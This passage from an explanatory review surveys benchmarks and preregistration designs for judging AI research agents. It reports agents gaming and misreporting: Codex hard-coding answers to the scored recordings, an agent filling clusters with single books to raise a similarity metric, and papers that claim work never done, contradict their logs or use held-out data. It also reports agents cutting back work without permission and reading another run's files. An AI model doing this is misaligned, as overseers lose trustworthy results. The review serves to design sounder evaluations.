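| What the agent does | Reading the paper | Reading logs and code | Judging the plan | Rebuilding the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes its own method but not the competitor | Only if the paper gives the settings | Yes | Only if the plan gives the settings | Yes |
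| Reports the best of five seeds as a typical result | No | Yes | No | No |
| Calculates balanced accuracy, then leaves it out | An expert might ask for it | Yes | Only if the plan omits it too | No |
| Never calculates balanced accuracy | An expert might ask for it | An expert might ask for it | An expert might ask for it | No |
| Tests only on easy, random label errors | An expert might object | An expert might object | An expert might object | No |
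| Gives up a good idea after a small test | Only if it writes up the failure | If the reviewer sees that the test was too small | Only if the plan gives the size | No |

"Yes" means that the evidence is available, but the measured hit rates show that reviewers often miss it. Reading the logs can detect the most kinds of unfair comparison, but it depends on a complete log. Judging the plan misses anything the agent decides after seeing results. Rebuilding the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or a reviewer's opinion, but it doesn't check the agent's choice of dataset and metric.

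All of these checks could miss a series of choices that are each reasonable but favor the same conclusion, like those made by the agents with prior beliefs in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. An auditor with the full log of one such project would find a stated reason for every step. Miao and colleagues could see the bias because they compared many projects, while a reviewer usually has only one.

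## Whether evaluators should fix the metric and the baseline

Reviewers miss many unfair comparisons even when they can read the logs. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the metric, the data and the baseline themselves. But then they learn nothing about how well an agent makes these choices, so some evaluators leave them to the agent and grade them. As a compromise, an evaluator can let the agent choose but make it commit to its choices before it sees any results.

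### Fixing the whole comparison

If an evaluator runs a strong baseline and tests the agent's method once on data the agent has never seen, the baseline shortfall and the selection gain both disappear. The measured gain is then the true gain, apart from noise, and the evaluator can compare agents directly.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes both the metric and the baseline for research on training algorithms, the procedures by which an AI model learns. It uses ten public research repositories on problems such as compressing a language model or making it forget certain information. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a repository's algorithm. It can check its progress with a quick test as often as it likes, but it submits only its code. Chi and colleagues then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a metric the agent could not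 compute. They run and score the original code the same way, with the same hardware, time limit and evaluator. On some tasks, the quick test and the final test draw on the same collection of examples, so the agent may have seen some of the test data.

The ten metrics have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert them to a common scale. Let x be the new model's result, b the baseline's, u that of a model that knows nothing about the task, and o the best possible result. Then:

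score = 0.1 × (x − u) / (b − u), if x is no better than b

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (o − b), if x is better than b

A score of 0.1 means that the agent has matched the original algorithm. On the skin photographs, a program that calls every mark harmless gets 90% accuracy, and the best possible is 100%. The agent's 93.1% would score 0.28 if the baseline were ordinary training (91.4%), but 0.09 if it were the tuned published method (93.6%). So a fixed baseline can still be weak, although evaluators have less to gain than the agent from choosing a weak one.

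Chi and colleagues tested six models at up to six levels of reasoning effort, which gave 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent made the algorithm worse or left no usable model.

Chi and colleagues didn't retune the original code, so it could be a weak baseline. A language model sorted 263 of the submissions by what the agent had changed. In 141, the agent had only tuned how the training ran, for example by changing its length or learning rate. These averaged 0.126, not much better than the original code. The other 122, in which the agent also changed how the model learns, averaged 0.226, partly because stronger agents made such changes more often. Quick tuning therefore gained little, but the baseline could still be weak, because an agent can't thoroughly tune a 12-hour run in four hours.

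An equal time limit also doesn't guarantee that both methods use the same amount of computing. One repository shrinks a language model by removing some of its weights in a single pass, without further training. An agent replaced this with a procedure that retrains the model after removing the weights, which cut the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. The original method had the same 12 hours available but didn't need them. Some researchers would call the agent's procedure a better algorithm and others would call it a different task, and they couldn't settle the disagreement from the score.

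*ResearchGym* takes its baselines from published work. Its designers started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and narrowed them to five. From each, they kept the datasets, scoring scripts and baseline code, and removed the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines. To check the setup, the designers put the removed method back and got scores close to those in the original paper.

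An agent running on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times and beat the baselines in one of the 15 attempts. It produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. The successful attempt, on explaining predictions about time series, also beat the method from the original paper.

The surveys of human papers suggest that some published baselines are weak, and *ResearchGym* uses the baselines the original researchers chose. Weak baselines can't explain the agent's failures, since they would have made its task easier. A bigger weakness is that the agent can run the scoring script while it works. A separate agent searches the logs for signs of cheating, such as changed scoring code, but it probably wouldn't flag an agent that just keeps whichever version scores best.

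*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem, which a later version corrected. In the first version, an agent improved an existing method over many rounds and was scored on its best test result from any round, which inflates the score when results are noisy. In the later version, the agent sees only validation scores. After 100 rounds, the software takes the form of the method with the best validation score and tests it once. Both versions protect the scoring code, and the later one also limits the agent to a list of files it may edit, so the comparison stays close to the original setup.

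The later version has 18 tasks. Zou and colleagues ran six research agents on it, all using GPT-5.4. The AI Scientist v2 had the highest average improvement, 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric. It usually chooses experiments by their test scores, but it couldn't do that here because it had no access to them. Autoresearch, a much simpler program by Andrej Karpathy, scored 0.192. It changes the code, measures the result and keeps the change if the score improves.

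These averages are slightly too high, because Zou and colleagues count any result below the baseline as zero. An agent whose methods were exactly as good as the baseline would show an average improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations of the measurement error. The baselines were also easy to beat, at least in the first version, because Zou and colleagues deliberately picked classic methods that left room for improvement. This is fine for comparing agents, because they all face the same baseline, but beating a classic method isn't necessarily an advance in the field.

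### What goes wrong with a fixed metric

The main objection to fixing the metric and the baseline is that choosing them is part of research. An evaluator who specifies accuracy for a cancer-detection task will never find out whether the agent would have noticed that accuracy hides missed cancers. Defenders can reply that inventing a better method is itself a valuable skill, and that a test of it is sound as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of general research ability.

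A fixed metric also gives the agent no reason to ask whether the metric is any good. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which Amazon used the Autoresearch approach on two parts of its book recommendation system. One part sorts books into three levels of nested clusters. Its metric was the average similarity of the books in a cluster, weighted 0.5 for the broadest level, 0.3 for the next and 0.2 for the narrowest.

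The agent found that it could raise this score by creating more clusters, because books in a small group resemble each other more. Many of the small clusters contained only one book, which made them useless for browsing. The team limited the agent's freedom to do this and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. Still, none of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met the targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted, a possibility the agent never raised as it kept optimising.

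They call this failure "metric fixation" and say the other system couldn't show it because it had only one target. That seems wrong, since a single target can be a bad one too. The team noticed the problem with the clusters because it was also looking at other measures. With only one score, an agent could have done equally useless work without anybody noticing.

Some agents go further and memorise the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents write part of an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The program must use an error-prone automatic transcript to work out which verses someone recited and where each one begins and ends, and it must reject recordings of anything else. The score is the sum of three error rates, so 0 is perfect, and an empty program scores 2. Claude Code and Codex each had three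 runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour.

At first the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score, and the report on each failure included the correct answer. Codex reached an average of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Many of those numbers were answers to individual recordings, which the instructions did not forbid including.

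Askarbekuly and colleagues then held back 107 recordings for a final test and told the agents about the test. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and stopped the runs from seeing one another's files, because one agent had read another's unfinished work. The memorised answers disappeared. Since they made all four changes at once, it is unclear which ones mattered.

They had also written down three predictions before this second study. One was that scores on the hidden recordings would narrow or reverse Codex's lead, and the lead did vanish. However, Codex was slightly better at finding and separating the verses, with an average error of 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121, so its general method had been good. It lost on the total score, 0.251 to 0.121, because one of its three programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. Only two of the 107 hidden recordings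 were of this kind, so under this metric the one mistake added 0.5 to that program's score and decided the comparison, even though the hidden data had stopped the memorising.

Agents can notice faults in the data they are given. Claude Code and Codex both identified the same training example as probably mislabelled and refused to fit their programs to it, and people later confirmed the error. However, neither seems to have objected to the scoring formula.

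An evaluator who fixes the metric can limit these problems by calculating several metrics and keeping some secret. On the skin photographs, the agent could work towards accuracy while the evaluator also recorded balanced accuracy. If accuracy rose and balanced accuracy fell, the evaluator would know that the agent had gained accuracy while getting worse on the rarer category.

### Grading the agent's choices

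The best reason to let agents choose the metric and baseline is that it directly tests whether they can choose well. An agent gains points for a revealing comparison and loses them for a flattering one. Kirgis and colleagues did this by asking researchers with unpublished papers to grade agents' answers to the questions those papers address. Experts can also write down what they want before the agents start.

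For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. The scientists proposed an unpublished follow-up study to each of 15 of their papers and listed what it would have to achieve. About half of the follow-up studies have no single metric to improve. In one, for example, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before it fails, so it must decide which experiment would answer the question. Some elements, such as the experimental setting, stay fixed to keep the results comparable with the original paper.

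Lee and colleagues turned the scientists' requirements into checklists, with a separate one for integrity. For instance, every number in a paper must match an entry in the logs. The agents knew these requirements in advance and had no time limit. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every requirement. On integrity alone, 21 papers passed, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those.

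| Integrity problem | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |

Misleading comparisons were much less common than mistakes and false claims about the work. But the scientists had already fixed parts of each study, so the agents had less room than usual to choose a flattering comparison. Lee and colleagues closely read the logs of 64 projects and found that in 21 of them the agent had cut back the work without permission, for example by making an easier comparison.

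No paper passed, but the test was strict, since a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. Lee and colleagues also counted how many papers passed at least 90% of the items on the scientists' main criteria for success. About a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's papers met that standard, as did a fifth of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

*EvalResearchBench* grades a narrower skill, the design of a test. Nine agents each had three hours, $100 for their own thinking and $100 for trials. Each agent had to write or select at least 100 questions, with scoring code, to measure how good AI models are at programming, office work and reasoning. The researchers then froze each test, ran it on 13 models, and compared the results with those of 14 established benchmarks. While they worked, the agents could not see nine of the models or the results of eight of the benchmarks.

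One measure of success was how often a test ranked two models in the same order as an established benchmark did. The best test, by Grok 4.7, did so for about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect test could reach only about 91%, because the benchmarks don't fully agree with one another. As a baseline, the researchers picked 120 questions at random from public sources, with a fixed number from each source, and this selection reached 68%. Only four of the eight completed tests ranked models better than the random selection when the researchers compared them on the same models. The ninth agent's test ran out of budget before scoring all the models.

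Claude Fable 5.1's test best matched the scores on the visible benchmarks, but Grok 4.7's best matched those on the hidden ones. Some of the tests cut off the models' answers, and in others a few heavily weighted questions determined most of the score. These look like failures of competence. Each agent had only one attempt, so small differences between them mean little.

The grading in *EvalResearchBench* needs no experts, because established benchmarks supply the right answers. But an agent that designed a better test than those benchmarks would lose points wherever its test disagreed with them. Evaluations that compare an agent's analysis with a list of expert-approved choices have the same drawback.

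People who object to this design usually point to the resources it requires and to the unreliability of graders, since even AI reviewers with full access to the files miss flaws and raise false alarms. Experts' time is the larger burden, but the scientists in Lee and colleagues' study had to set their requirements only once for all nine agents to work on the same studies. The automated grading then took 63 hours in total, about 28 minutes per paper, compared with 1,943 hours for the agents' own work.

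Precise requirements also make grading easier, because checking whether a number appears in a log takes less judgement than deciding whether a paper is good. The grades are still open to some doubt because the grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent that got the best grades. Lee and colleagues had it grade each paper four times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors but wouldn't correct a bias toward its own style of work.

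### Making the agent commit

An evaluator can let the agent choose the comparison but prevent it from adapting that choice to the results. The agent first explores on its training and validation data, then submits a plan that specifies the metric, the baselines, the datasets, the number of seeds and the result that would count as an improvement. After receiving the plan, the evaluator runs the agent's code on test data the agent has never seen. The report must include every comparison in the plan. This procedure, called preregistration, removes most of the selection gain while still showing what the agent considers a fair test.

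Written instructions aren't enough to make agents keep adequate records and follow their plans. Lee and colleagues required records such as a plan dated before the final experiments, logs for every seed and a list of everything the agent had tried, but 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. Agents also departed from their own plans in the 117 agent-written computer-science papers, despite the guidelines.

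Evaluators can enforce most of these rules with software. Zou and colleagues' program never shows the agent a test score. Askarbekuly and colleagues made agents save a separate version of the code for every experiment, so the history includes failed attempts. Chi and colleagues accept only code and run it themselves, so the agent can't report a number that the code didn't produce. These methods would also work if the agent chose the metric.

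Tuning every method equally takes more compute. Suppose the skin-mark study compares the agent's method, ordinary training and a published method on two datasets. Trying 50 settings for each method on each dataset takes 300 training runs, while the final comparison with five seeds takes only 30. An evaluator could cut the tuning to 60 runs by trying only ten settings for each method on each dataset. But this may favour methods that are easy to tune, so the report should include the number of settings tried for each method.

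Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results. With two metrics, two baselines and two datasets, the skin-mark study has eight versions. The agent's method won in only one of the four that the first section worked out. A paper that showed all of them could hardly claim a general improvement. An extra metric takes almost no extra compute, because it uses predictions the agent already has, while an extra baseline or dataset requires new training runs.

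*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* argues that this kind of reporting doesn't protect adequately against p-hacking, because somebody still has to choose which versions to run. An agent could add ten weak baselines to its list and win most of the comparisons. That is a good reason for the evaluator to draw up the list, or to collect it from many independent analyses as Miao and colleagues did. Reporting several versions still seems better than reporting one, since readers can at least see from a list what is missing.

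The more serious objection to commitment is that an agent can commit to a bad comparison. If the skin-mark agent committed in advance to comparing its method's accuracy with that of ordinary training, the 1.7-point gain would probably hold up on the hidden data, but readers would still get the wrong idea of the method. Preregistration reduces the selection gain but not the baseline shortfall, so somebody has to judge the plan before the evaluator runs it. Language models can do this only moderately well. An evaluator could also add one strong baseline of their own to every plan, which would keep the agent's choices visible and limit the damage from a poor choice.

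### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration normally works because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist. It stops working when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can try many prompts first and then "preregister" the one that gave the desired result.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* proposes that researchers commit to running their analysis on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the exact prompts, settings, data and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule might name four companies and exclude small or specialised models, and it must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result. This makes p-hacking harder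 because a prompt tuned to produce a false result on one model often won't produce it on the next.

To test this, the researchers used two questions whose true answers they knew. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

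When the researchers ran the same combination on the next model to be released, 17 of 23 false effects (74%) disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) disappeared on the calorie question. They followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven false effects from the previous model didn't appear on Grok 4.20. When the researchers built a real difference into the calorie data, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

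In the calorie experiment, 73% of the false effects disappeared on a fresh attempt, which is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of cases, so a false effect that came from luck would disappear about 69% of the time. This doesn't count against preregistration, which is supposed to expose lucky results. But 27% of the false effects survived, far more than the 5% that a conventional significance test allows. A stricter threshold would help, and the researchers note that 59% would correspond to the 5% level.

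A research agent could use the same protocol when its claim is about language models, for instance that one way of writing prompts beats another. To make this work, an evaluator would need several things:

- a plan that a program can run without further decisions, including what to do if a model gives unusable answers
- a registration date that the agent can't change
- a rule for which models qualify, which the agent can't reinterpret later
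- somebody other than the agent to run the final test

The wait is a smaller problem than it seems. With four companies on the list, someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days per project, so an agent would usually have to finish before the result came in. That might be an advantage, because the agent would have to write down what it expected and why.

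Evaluators could also hold back existing models instead of waiting for new ones, as *EvalResearchBench* did with nine of its models. They would need to restrict the agent's internet access so that it couldn't try the hidden models itself. The agent may still know from its training data how these models behave, which it couldn't know about unreleased models.

For research that doesn't involve language models, the evaluator needs something else the agent can't have seen. In the skin-mark study, this could be photographs taken after the agent registered its plan, ideally at a different hospital. Rerunning the experiment with new seeds would be easier, but it would only catch results that depended on lucky seeds. If the agent had tuned its method to the quirks of one dataset, new seeds on the same data would reproduce the gain.

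No published study seems to have applied this protocol to a research agent's own experiments. The trial on the two questions also used 11 ready-made combinations, whereas an agent can search through thousands and might find a false effect that carries over to newer models. The researchers tested some strategic choices, such as registering whichever combination had produced the strongest false effect, and at least 60% of the effects still disappeared. When they looked at one company's models at a time, at least 50% disappeared, though some of these results rest on very few cases.

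### Which design answers which question

In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. For example, a score on hidden test data supports a claim about performance on that task, but a claim about how an agent makes decisions needs evidence about those decisions. By this reasoning, whether evaluators should fix the metric and the baseline depends on the question they want to answer.

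| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable design | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent invent a better method? | Fix the metric, data and baseline, and hide the test set | Chi and colleagues, Zou and colleagues | Whether the agent would have chosen a fair comparison |
| Does the agent exploit a flawed score? | Fix a visible metric, then check the work on hidden data and other metrics | Askarbekuly and colleagues | Flaws that the extra checks share |
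| Can the agent design a good test of other systems? | Let it build one, then compare the results with established tests | *EvalResearchBench* | Whether it would judge its own work as fairly |
| Can the agent carry out a whole study? | Leave the choices open and have experts set the requirements | Lee and colleagues | Good work that the requirements didn't anticipate |
| Is a particular result from an agent real? | Make the agent commit, then test on something it can't have seen | *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking*, for studies by people | A weak baseline that the agent committed to |
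| How much does the freedom to choose inflate an agent's results? | Score the same work with the agent's comparison and with a fixed one | No published study yet | Good ideas that the agent gave up |
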